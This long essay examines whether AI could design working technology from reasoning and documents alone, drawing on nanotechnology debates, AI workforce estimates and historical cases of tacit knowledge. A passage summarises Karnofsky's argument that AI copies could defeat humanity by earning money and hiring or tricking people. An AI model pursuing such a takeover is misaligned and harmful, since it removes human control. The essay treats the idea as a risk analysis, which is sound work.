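A complicated machine is likely to work first time only if each of its parts is very likely to work. If a device has 100 parts, and each independently has a 99% chance of working untested, the whole device works first time with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. That probability rises to about 90% if each part has a 99.9% chance of working, and falls to roughly 1 in 38,000 if each has a 90% chance. Spare parts and generous tolerances would improve these odds, but they would also make the machine heavier, slower or more expensive. Robust design helps much less when designers don't know what customers want, which Lee thinks companies can learn only by offering them something.

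The history of nanotechnology supports both sides a little. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a researcher who writes as titotal, describes a project that began in the early 2000s and aimed to build diamond-like structures by positioning reactive molecules one at a time. Theorists found some promising designs for the first steps, but the experimenters failed because they couldn't get reliable images of the diamond surface. Better designs for the same material would not have solved that problem. However, titotal suggests that with today's faster software the theorists might have had time to study silicon too, which might have given the experimenters something they could use. A designer who had considered more materials from the start might have avoided the obstacle, much as Bostrom imagines.

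### A billion years to think

A commenter on titotal's post proposed an extreme version of the question. Suppose 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers had perfect memories, never died, and could think for a billion years, with $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations for simulations but essentially no experiments. The commenter gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology.

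Another commenter thought the team would have no chance at all, and replied with a simpler puzzle. Someone is holding up a number of fingers behind their back, and the team has a billion years to decide on a single guess without looking.

The team can't do better than chance at this, and Yudkowsky's account of the limit implies the same, since nothing the team knows is related to the number of fingers. It's less clear how many of the facts engineers need are like this. Some certainly are, such as how much ore is in a particular hill, or which bolts in a particular plant have corroded. Games like Go are at the other extreme. Their rules determine everything, and the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play without studying any human games.

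The properties of a molecule fall in between. Physicists know the equations that determine them, but solving those equations exactly takes too much computing for all but the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations. The critic pointed out that a common approximation is inaccurate for the weak forces between molecules that matter most in these machines, and that a team with no laboratory would struggle to tell when its simulations were wrong. Checking against published results would help only partly, because some of those results are mistaken and the team wouldn't know which.

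This is a serious practical difficulty, but it's different from the case of the fingers. More computing power or a better approximation could in principle give the right answer about the molecule, and an experiment is often just an easier way to get it, whereas no amount of computing will reveal the ore in the hill. Another commenter, Veedrac, listed several things a superintelligence might try, including looking for regularities that people have missed in existing data, keeping to materials for which simple approximations work well, and emailing a laboratory to ask for a few especially useful measurements. The last seems the most realistic, since an AI that needs ten well-chosen experiments is in a much better position than one that must do without any.

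The reader who proposed the billion years also guessed that such a team, given every book and a huge amount of video from the world of 1900, could probably design almost all modern inventions to work first time, although many would be massively over-engineered. The critic called this hindsight, because everyone now knows that planes and rockets are possible. (Models trained only on old texts offer a partial test.)

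Ten thousand people thinking for a billion years would do 10 trillion person-years of thinking. A million copies of an AI, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would need a million years to match that. So even a confident yes would have little bearing on the AI systems that people are likely to build soon. The reader similarly argued that what an extremely powerful superintelligence could do isn't very important, because weaker AIs will have made humanity obsolete before anyone builds one.

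### Taking over the stock

Those weaker AIs would have to acquire much of what humanity already knows, and reading it is the easiest part. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, notes that even a small language model already knows more than any non-expert about both particle physics and leaky drains. He expects future models to keep most known facts on hand, because storing facts takes so few resources. No human expert comes close to this breadth. However, reading supplies only explicit knowledge, and only the part that its owners have published or are willing to share. It is a separate question whether a machine can also learn tacit skills from records of people at work.

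Copying an AI would copy its tacit knowledge too. Patel imagines Google with a million AI software engineers, each as good as the company's best, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact." Nobody would have to put the skill into words, so copying would avoid Polanyi's problem without solving it.

Apprenticeship spreads skill much more slowly than copying a trained AI would. Suppose it takes five years to train an apprentice, and every skilled person trains one apprentice at a time. The number of skilled people then doubles every five years. Getting from one master to a million takes 20 doublings, or a century, and longer if anyone retires. A company could make a million copies of a trained AI as fast as it could find computers to run them on.

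Patel thinks companies would copy whole teams too, such as the one that built SpaceX in its early years. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says outstanding corporations can't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, and nobody can copy people. AI firms wouldn't have this problem, at least for the work AIs do.

Patel assumes, though, that somebody already has an AI as good as Google's best engineers. Copying can spread a skill to any number of machines, but one of them has to acquire it first.

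Copies of an AI could acquire skills faster by pooling what they learn. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. He pictures a central AI that sends out specialised copies and then absorbs their experience through written summaries, exchanges of internal representations, or direct changes to the network's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).

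Pooling experience could matter for rare events. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 20 years of running a machine. A technician with one machine might see it twice in a career and might retire without mentioning it to anyone. A thousand copies of an AI, each running its own machine, would see it about once a week. If they shared what they learned, all of them would know what to do after the first time. Pooling makes better use of physical experience, but the copies would still need a thousand machines to learn from.

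Pooling is much more speculative than copying. Anyone with a model's file can copy it today, but Patel is relying on future methods to combine what millions of copies have learned without losing anything. He gives only 25% odds that his overall picture is roughly right.

Ownership would also limit how widely AIs share know-how. Patel expects that if companies can copy good workers at will, data and specialised knowledge will become their main protection against rivals. General Motors could then have AI engineers as capable as Tesla's but still lack Tesla's driving records. This is close to Lee's view that knowledge will stay dispersed. Each company's AIs might share know-how with one another but not with other companies' AIs. AIs collectively could then surpass humanity without any single system doing so.

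Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, relies mainly on numbers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, he supposes that an AI can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and no more. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training this AI takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ a second. The computing power that went into training could then run the AI for

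$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years.}$$

That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each, a workforce equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

He concludes only that AIs could defeat humanity if they tried. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who can act on Earth only over the internet. Such people could do an enormous amount of research, programming and trading, but they would have to hire or trick people on Earth into doing physical work, such as pouring concrete, at least until they had robots.

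### Three hundred thousand person-years

A rough calculation shows what these numbers might mean for a large project. Suppose 100,000 people work for three years, which is about the scale Grace had in mind for the Manhattan Project. That comes to 300,000 person-years. A million copies working at ten times human speed supply 10 million person-years every year, so they would need

$$\frac{300{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000 \times 10} = 0.03 \text{ years} \approx 11 \text{ days.}$$

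If the copies also worked around the clock, while people work about 40 hours a week, it would take two or three days.

A million copies is a plausible number. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a piece for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how many human workers OpenAI's computers could match on tasks that AI could already do. They put the output of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). It is hard to say how many tokens equal a person's working day, so they used two methods. The first assumed that people think at perhaps 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give 80 million workers. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 typically needed for a software task that took a person an hour, between 100,000 and a million, which would give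 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two, they estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support* (2026) reaches a similar figure, 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026, but for the whole world. Its global total is this low partly because it defines a worker as producing 57.6 million tokens a month. That is about 2.9 million per working day, 12 times the figure based on human thinking speed. Such estimates depend at least as much on the definition of a worker as on the number of chips.

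The supply of computing power is growing quickly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of memory chips to estimate how many AI agents the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run. Epoch AI's summary gives 33 to 171 million at once for today's most capable models. The upper estimate for cheap models is nearly 2 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). Delays in building data centres could push these dates back, but Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold over the same period.

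The tenfold speed is harder to assess. Leading agents produce about 100 tokens a second, roughly 12 times the pace of human thought. But at that rate, GPT-5 would take between 17 minutes and nearly three hours to produce the tokens it needed for a task that takes a person an hour. It might be three or four times faster than a person, or much slower. Newer models may well need fewer tokens.

More copies can make up for lower speed, as long as the work divides easily. Ten million agents working at human speed do as much as a million working at ten times that speed, and would use 6% to 30% of the computing capacity that Li and Bye project. A single project would struggle to get that much because other users want it too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

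Some people in the field expect much more. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, has written of millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed by about 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. At that speed, the 11 days would shrink to about two. Overall, a million copies seems realistic within a year or two for a very well-funded project, while a reliable tenfold speed-up on real work seems plausible but less certain.

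### What the sum omits

None of this means that AI could have finished the Manhattan Project in 11 days. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the three years goes on thinking, and the rest on building plants, waiting for materials and running trials. In this example the copies do the thinking 100 times faster than the original staff, so the project takes

$$T = 3\left(\frac{f}{100} + 1 - f\right) \text{ years.}$$

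The project still lasts about 18 months if thinking takes up half the time, and about four months if it takes up 90%. A project that overlapped its thinking with its building could finish somewhat sooner, and one whose thinking didn't divide neatly among a million copies would take longer.

The person-years also include a lot of manual work, which software can't do. Robots might do it eventually, but Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* that robots are physical objects. A company can copy a program a million times in an afternoon, but someone has to manufacture each robot.

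The calculation also assumes that every copy already knows its job. In their 2025 estimate, Denain and colleagues stressed that people could do many tasks that AI couldn't, however much computing power it used. If a model lacks a skill that a plant depends on, a million copies of it lack that skill too, and would have to learn it from records, from the people who have it, or from their own mistakes. Denain and colleagues also note that millions of AIs that learned on the job and shared the results could pick up missing skills very quickly. How quickly would depend on how much of each skill the records contain, how long each trial takes, and whether the people who know the work are willing to teach it.

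## Whether a technology can be rebuilt from documents alone

People have often tried to reproduce a technology that worked elsewhere, using papers, patents, drawings or stolen reports. These attempts are some of the best evidence of how much of a skill the records contain. If a competent group with good documents and the right materials still fails until someone comes and shows them how, then the documents lacked something. An AI that had read the same documents would lack it too, unless it could work out the missing part or find it by trial and error.

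### A laser that nobody built from the literature

In the late 1960s, many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. Electricity passing through dense gas tends to form an arc, but a laser needs an even discharge. In early 1968, a Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem by sending very short pulses of electricity across the tube instead of along it. The laboratory kept the work secret for two years and announced its "TEA laser" (for transversely excited atmospheric pressure) in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the basic version could build another in a few days.

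Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how British laboratories learned to build a TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he asked people at each laboratory he visited for the names of others, and found seven in Britain that had built or were building one. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every British physics department, went through grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original TEA laser papers. These methods turned up three, four and one laboratories respectively, all of which he already knew about. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

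Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who did build one had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve links he traced involved someone temporarily moving to another laboratory. The teacher also had to have built the laser. Twice, people told Collins about failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

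Some of what the learners lacked could have been written in a sentence. One British laboratory received equations for the curved surfaces of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very accurately, and it couldn't make them. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. Collins thought better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

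In other cases there was nobody to ask, because even the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them. One builder had four conflicting theories of how the device worked. Another British group made what looked like an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

The documents in this case often left out details on purpose. Scientists wrote the early articles mainly to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough for someone else to do the work. Scientists also held back in person, answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. The study is therefore a better test of how much people write down when they are competing with their readers than of how much they could write down. The amount they do write down matters for an AI that learns from the published literature.

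A later article was much more complete, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. Before trying to follow it, an American university laboratory phoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

The sample is small, too. Suppose seven laboratories had each made one serious attempt from documents, with the same independent chance $p$ of success. All seven would fail with probability $(1-p)^7$, which is about 5% even when $p$ is 0.35. A laboratory that can phone an expert also has little reason to keep struggling with the papers. Collins didn't claim that building the laser without help was impossible. He noted that a British defence laboratory and a French one had been no more than six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version.

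Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes a similar pattern with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. By Dennis's account, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the machine, but other laboratories often couldn't build one without a former student of Lawrence's. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work.

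### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins's second case, recounted in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), took far longer. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors needed mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck. The higher a material's quality factor, or $Q$, the more slowly the ringing dies away. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups in America, Australia and Scotland tried to repeat this, but none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

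To measure $Q$, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and watches the vibration fade. Energy also leaks out through the thread, the clamp and the remaining air. These losses add up, so that roughly

$$\frac{1}{Q_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{1}{Q_{\text{crystal}}} + \frac{1}{Q_{\text{leaks}}}$$

If the crystal's own $Q$ is 400 million but the leaks alone would limit it to 57 million, the measured value is about 50 million. An experimenter who gets that value repeatedly could easily attribute it to the sapphire, although it is mostly due to the thread and the clamp.

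In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of hanging it without getting past about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal wasn't as good as he had said. He came back with another one in June 1999, and after a further week they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later did the same at Stanford, on an American crystal with no Russian present.

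What they had learned from Checkhov was a mixture of things:

- He used a very short thread, so that its vibrations were less likely to match the crystal's.
- He made trial runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the time spent pumping out air.
- He used fine Chinese silk, where the Glasgow group had used piano wire.
- He greased the thread, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose.
- He kept making tiny changes for days before he believed that a reading was the best he could get.

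The first three are easy to write down, and some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow team, published in English in 1985, recommended a fatty film "(e.g., pork fat)" where the thread touches the crystal. It also included a diagram showing a very short thread, although Collins points out that a reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic. Readers had the information but couldn't tell that it mattered. An AI that had read the book would also have known about the pork fat. It is much less clear that it would have picked that line out from everything else that might affect the result, though it could at least have put grease on a list of things to vary.

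The right amount of grease is harder to convey. Too much makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. An experimenter Collins watched could judge the amount from the look of the band the thread left on the crystal, but couldn't explain how. A camera might well record the same band, so a machine could probably learn this skill from examples, if anybody had collected them.

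The skill was much easier to pass on than the 20-year delay suggests. For much of that time the Cold War kept the two sides apart, and the Moscow team let others suspect that it had special crystals made for military use. Once the visits began, success took about a year. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. He also mentions that in July 1999, weeks after the Glasgow result, an Australian group reported an independent replication using a different kind of thread.

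### Knowing that it can be done

The Glasgow group named patience as the main thing they had learned. How patient it makes sense to be depends on how confident someone is that the result is real. Let $p$ be the experimenter's initial confidence that a high reading is possible, and $s$ the chance that any one attempt would succeed if it is. After $n$ failures, confidence should have fallen to

$$\frac{p\,(1-s)^n}{p\,(1-s)^n + 1 - p}$$

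If $s$ is 5% and $n$ is 20, the number of ways the Glasgow group tried to hang the crystal, someone who began 50% confident should now be about 26% confident and might reasonably stop, while someone who began at 95% should still be at about 87%. The Glasgow group came home from Moscow convinced, though they had seen no high reading there, because they had watched the Russians work and trusted them. Another physicist told Collins much the same about an older type of laser that takes enormous patience to start: "Once you know it will go you can do it."

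Papers could supply some of this confidence. Collins suggests that experimenters should report how many attempts a result took, for example that the first success came after 165 runs over 17 months and that a new sample now needs about seven runs. A reader who had failed 20 times would then know that this was normal.

Anyone copying an existing technology knows that it works. An AI catching up with humanity would have this advantage for everything people can already do, but it would lose it when it tried to go further, because nobody would have shown that the next step was possible.

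### National weapons programmes

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on skills that exist only in people. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, a government that wanted the weapons back would face something closer to "reinvention rather than simply copying".

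Mackenzie and Spinardi's main historical evidence is how long other countries took to build an atomic bomb after the United States. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the argument, compares the Soviet and British programmes. By June 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American design from a spy. It also had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave the work top priority. Copying the design still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Several British scientists had worked on the American project in person, but Britain's attempt at a copy also took longer than the original and produced a significantly different design.

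It's hard to say how much of this was due to missing skills. Both countries also had to build an industry, and in the Soviet Union they had to do it in the ruins left by the war. Suppose that working out the design takes a time $D$, building the plants takes a time $P$, and the two go on side by side. The project then takes about

$$T = \max(D, P)$$

If building the plants takes four years, perfect documents could cut the design work from three years to one without shortening the project. The British case also fits poorly with the tacit-knowledge explanation. Britain had people with first-hand experience, which should have helped a lot if missing skills were the main obstacle. Their experience may have helped less than one would expect, because a few scientists could know only part of what thousands of people had done, and a 1946 American law cut off further help.

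Dennis gives an example from inside the United States, where a shortage of plants is a less likely explanation for failure. In 1952 the government set up a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, with access to everything the first had written down. Its first two tests failed. But the newcomers had deliberately tried something very different from the older laboratory's work, so this wasn't really an attempt to copy.

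Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably makes a programme slower and more expensive without stopping it. The cases fit this conclusion better than any stronger one. MacKenzie and Spinardi use "uninvented" only in a qualified sense, and concede that a crude weapon might take much less time. People who write about disarmament still disagree. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* takes the other side, arguing that a second attempt would be "vastly easier" because everyone knows it is possible. The two positions are compatible, since a task can be far easier than it was the first time and still take years.

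### Three newcomers with a library

An American experiment in the 1960s came closer to testing whether documents alone are enough. Officials at Livermore wanted to know whether a country without access to any secrets could design a nuclear weapon. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a group that publishes declassified government records, the laboratory gave the task in 1964 to two physicists with new doctorates and no experience working on weapons. A third joined the following year. They could use published material and the laboratory's computers, but nothing classified. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through a facial expression.

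The Nth Country Experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The physicists had produced a design that they considered credible without a test. James Frank, the experienced designer who edited the report, told them afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes from this that scientific know-how wasn't the limiting factor.

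The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) had already argued against that conclusion in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He points out that censors removed nearly everything in the report that bears on whether the design would have worked. In the remaining passages, the laboratory's own reviewers call the team's confidence unwarranted, and only the three physicists say the weapon would have performed as planned. Wellerstein adds that experienced designers got their confidence from a long history of tests, which the newcomers didn't have.

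Records the Archive has published since then are a little more favourable to the team. When Frank introduced the physicists' briefings to officials, he said the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice from the time called the design workable. But the standard for success is still secret, so it's hard to know how much these statements prove.

The team also had help that a reader with only documents would lack. Nautilus reports that the three could describe a test they wanted to run, and anonymous weapons designers would calculate the result and send it back. Frank also suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

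The participants also never had to build anything. Wellerstein thinks a design on paper is a very small part of the job, and the plants budgeted for in an appendix to the report had several hundred staff. So the experiment is decent evidence that able newcomers can get a long way towards a plan by reading, particularly if someone answers their questions, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could have carried the plan out.

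### Coal, dyes and captured factories

In industry, the skills that were hardest to copy often belonged to people who wrote very little. In the eighteenth century, Britain learned to use coal as the fuel for making glass, steel and other goods, and France wanted to do the same. *John R. Harris* (1998), Eugene Ferguson's obituary for the Society for the History of Technology, credits Harris, a historian who spent much of his career studying this transfer, with showing that coal-burning techniques were much harder to transfer than machines. A machine could be smuggled out and taken apart, but furnace workers relied on "knacks" that they had learned from older workers and that no engineer or owner had designed. Harris thought Britain's fifty-year industrial lead depended crucially on these workers.

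Britain passed a law in 1719 to stop skills from leaving the country. France kept recruiting key workers anyway, according to the publisher's summary of Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*. But *On Early Technology Transfer*, from the European Route of Industrial Heritage, notes that migrants often struggled to repeat their own processes abroad, where the raw materials and tools were different. Spies who didn't understand what they were looking at did even worse.

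Patents are a more direct test of written knowledge, because the law requires an inventor to describe the invention in exchange for protection. During the First World War, the United States seized German-owned patents and then licensed many of the chemical ones to American firms. In *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), the economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena used nearly 130,000 chemical patents to compare changes in American invention between narrow fields where firms received licences and similar fields where they did not. American inventors went on to patent about 20% more in the licensed fields.

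So access to the German patents clearly helped, though the laser study might lead one to expect the opposite. But a licence also gave a firm the legal right to make the product, and the firm could then learn by making it. The patent study measures new American inventions, which don't show whether anyone could follow the German descriptions as written. At least one large firm, DuPont, didn't want to rely on them. It was trying to build up a dye business and hired chemists away from the German company Bayer soon after the war.

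After 1945 the Allies tried to take German technology on a much larger scale. Their investigators searched factories and laboratories, questioned the staff, and copied enormous numbers of documents, many of which the American government then offered for sale to any firm. In *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), the historian Douglas O'Reagan argues that the documents were much less useful than the planners had hoped, and that successful transfer usually needed German specialists or lasting contact with them. This is probably the closest historical parallel to giving an AI a company's archives, although the firms had to find the useful pages by hand, and an AI could read all of them.

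### The copies nobody studies

These cases are not a random sample, because sociologists have little to write about when laboratories build a device just by following the instructions. Collins says he chose the TEA laser partly because it suited his argument, and that it was probably untypical because the field was new and the work experimental.

The distortion could be very large. Let $h$ be the true share of technologies that people can't copy without personal contact, and suppose scholars are $w$ times as likely to study one of these as one that people copy easily. The share of difficult cases in the literature is then

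$$\frac{h\,w}{h\,w + 1 - h}$$

If only 20% of technologies are difficult to rebuild from documents, and scholars are $w = 20$ times as likely to publish on a difficult case as on an easy one, difficult cases make up 83% of what they publish. Nobody knows either number. The literature therefore shows that documents sometimes aren't enough, but gives almost no indication of how often.

The evidence is somewhat biased in the other direction too, because a group that reads the papers, fails and gives up may leave no trace. Collins's seven also exclude the British group with the useless copy of a laser, because that group had entered the field too recently.

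A missing material can also look like a missing skill. French manufacturers tried for more than a century to match the steel made in Sheffield. The scientist René-Antoine de Réaumur published a long treatise on turning iron into steel in 1722, but French steel still rarely reached the same quality. The Sheffield makers used very pure iron from Sweden, while the French mostly used their own. In the mid-nineteenth century the engineer Frédéric Le Play concluded that nobody could make French iron good enough, and that the only solution was to buy from Sweden as the English did. The knowledge the French most needed, that they had to use Swedish iron, could be written in one sentence. The furnace workers' skill surely mattered too, but it could not have made up for the wrong iron.

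Most of these studies also examine a technique while it is new, when the least of it has been written down. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Today a laboratory buys a machine and trains its staff to use it. Companies now sell ready-made particle accelerators too, so a customer no longer needs a student of Lawrence's. An AI trying to reproduce the technology of 1970 would find much of the old craft written down or built into equipment it could order. It would find less help with skills people have only just learned, which it would also need to match humanity as a whole.

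## Whether people built up their know-how by understanding or by copying

Anyone who rebuilds a laser or a bomb is catching up with people who already have one. Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for the process by which people came to have such things in the first place. Each generation copies what the last one knew and adds to it, so know-how grows beyond what any one person could invent. Anthropologists disagree about where the additions come from. Some think people mostly copy whoever is doing well, introduce small changes by accident or on a hunch, and keep the changes that work, often without knowing why. Others think people improve things mainly because they understand what causes what.

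This affects how much a better reasoner could contribute. If causal understanding drove the growth of know-how, better reasoning should speed it up. If know-how grew mainly by copying and selection, then reasoning was never its main source, and it's less obvious that an AI with much better reasoning would add a lot. (Even then, people may have relied on copying because they reason badly about complicated things, and history would say little about a machine that reasons well.)

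### Ferns and cassava

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the case for copying in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. Some of his evidence comes from European explorers who ran out of supplies in places where other people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were starving beside Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. They began to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but grew weaker despite eating plenty of it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha rinsed nardoo flour with a lot of water and baked it in ash, which probably made it safer, but the explorers skipped these steps. Burke and Wills died, and King survived by living with the Yandruwandha until a rescue party came.

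Cassava is a better example because common sense is misleading here. The bitter varieties of this South American root release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Amazon scrape and grate the root, wash it to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but the remaining cyanide can cause serious harm over years. A cook who tried skipping the other steps would therefore see no immediate ill effects and conclude they were pointless. After the Portuguese took cassava to Africa, people there often prepared it without the full process, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in some areas.

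Copying clearly beat individual reasoning in both cases. But the people who relied on reasoning lacked a measurement. A modern chemist who can test for cyanide would know which steps matter and could probably design a shorter process. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes a related objection, that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works may be unable to adapt it when the materials or surroundings change.

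The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a much larger role. In his view, humans evolved to occupy a "cognitive niche", in which they get past the defences of plants and animals by working out how things behave. A hunter can think of a new trap in an afternoon, while animals take many generations to evolve better defences. Pinker's examples include the San hunters of the Kalahari, who infer an animal's condition and likely path from its tracks. He also counts language and cooperation as part of the niche, because they let people learn what others have worked out.

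### Toddlers and apes

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On the physical tests, such as finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a stick, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, which included learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. If human success came mainly from better reasoning about the physical world, one might expect even young children to do better than chimpanzees on the physical tests.

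Henrich takes this as evidence that people start out with a special ability to learn from others, and get much of their apparent cleverness from what they then learn. That fits the results, but the children were very young, while some of the chimpanzees were adults, and human reasoning might develop later. Testing adults wouldn't settle this, because adults have spent years absorbing numbers, tools and ways of solving problems from other people. The experimenters were also human, which may have made the social tests easier for the children.

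### A wheel that got faster

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by starting a small tradition from scratch. Maxime Derex and colleagues published the best-known example in 2019. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Lille experiment. It used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track and had a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Students worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Everyone after the first person in a chain could see the settings and speeds of the previous person's last two attempts. Afterwards, the students took a ten-question test in which they had to pick the faster of two wheels each time.

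Across 14 chains, the wheel's average speed on each person's last attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first person to about 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. But test scores stayed at roughly 4.5 out of 10, so people's understanding of the wheel apparently hadn't improved.

In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels ended up no faster than those in the other chains. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the hub and on where the wheel's centre of mass is at the start. People who inherited a theory about one of these factors did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, probably because they stopped trying a wide range of settings.

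The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected the test was at fault. Each question had a third option, "no difference", which was always wrong, so anyone who assumed all three answers were equally common would lose marks regardless of what they understood. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they describe rebuilding the wheel, writing longer tests without that option, and adding a control group who had never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed.

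Högberg and colleagues ran the experiment again in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the multiple-choice test were not clearly related to speed, but people who made faster wheels also wrote better theories, and the theories improved up to the fourth person in the chain. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. That seems right. However, all the Gothenburg chains passed on their theories, so people's understanding may itself have built up partly by copying the theory of the person before them.

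The wheel got faster in every version, so improvement by copying is easy to reproduce. It's much less clear that it happens without understanding. Even in Lille, participants didn't move the weights at random. Each weight had 12 positions, which gives $12^4 = 20{,}736$ possible wheels, and a chain made only 25 attempts. Good hunches about where to put the weights probably saved a great deal of searching, even if people couldn't apply them to a written test. (The hunches may have come from physics lessons or from playing with toys, so they may be partly inherited know-how too.)

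Osiurak and Reynaud argue in *The elephant in the room* that researchers have concentrated on teaching and imitation and neglected people's ability to reason about objects. Copying may even depend on this ability. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* describes this ability, technical reasoning, as a way to reconstruct a technique instead of copying it blindly. In a 2025 brain-imaging study, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, the brain areas involved in technical reasoning were active while people only watched someone make a tool or teach toolmaking.

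Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, accept that people reason in complex ways but reply that Osiurak and Reynaud overlook the time and energy a person would need to acquire skills without learning from others. Even a person who can work out how to make a bow may be better off copying one.

### When people copy a bad idea

Copying successful people doesn't always produce progress. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest kind. Participants worked in chains of four generations, with three people in each generation. Every newcomer saw the scores and advice of the three people in the previous generation and chose one to learn from.

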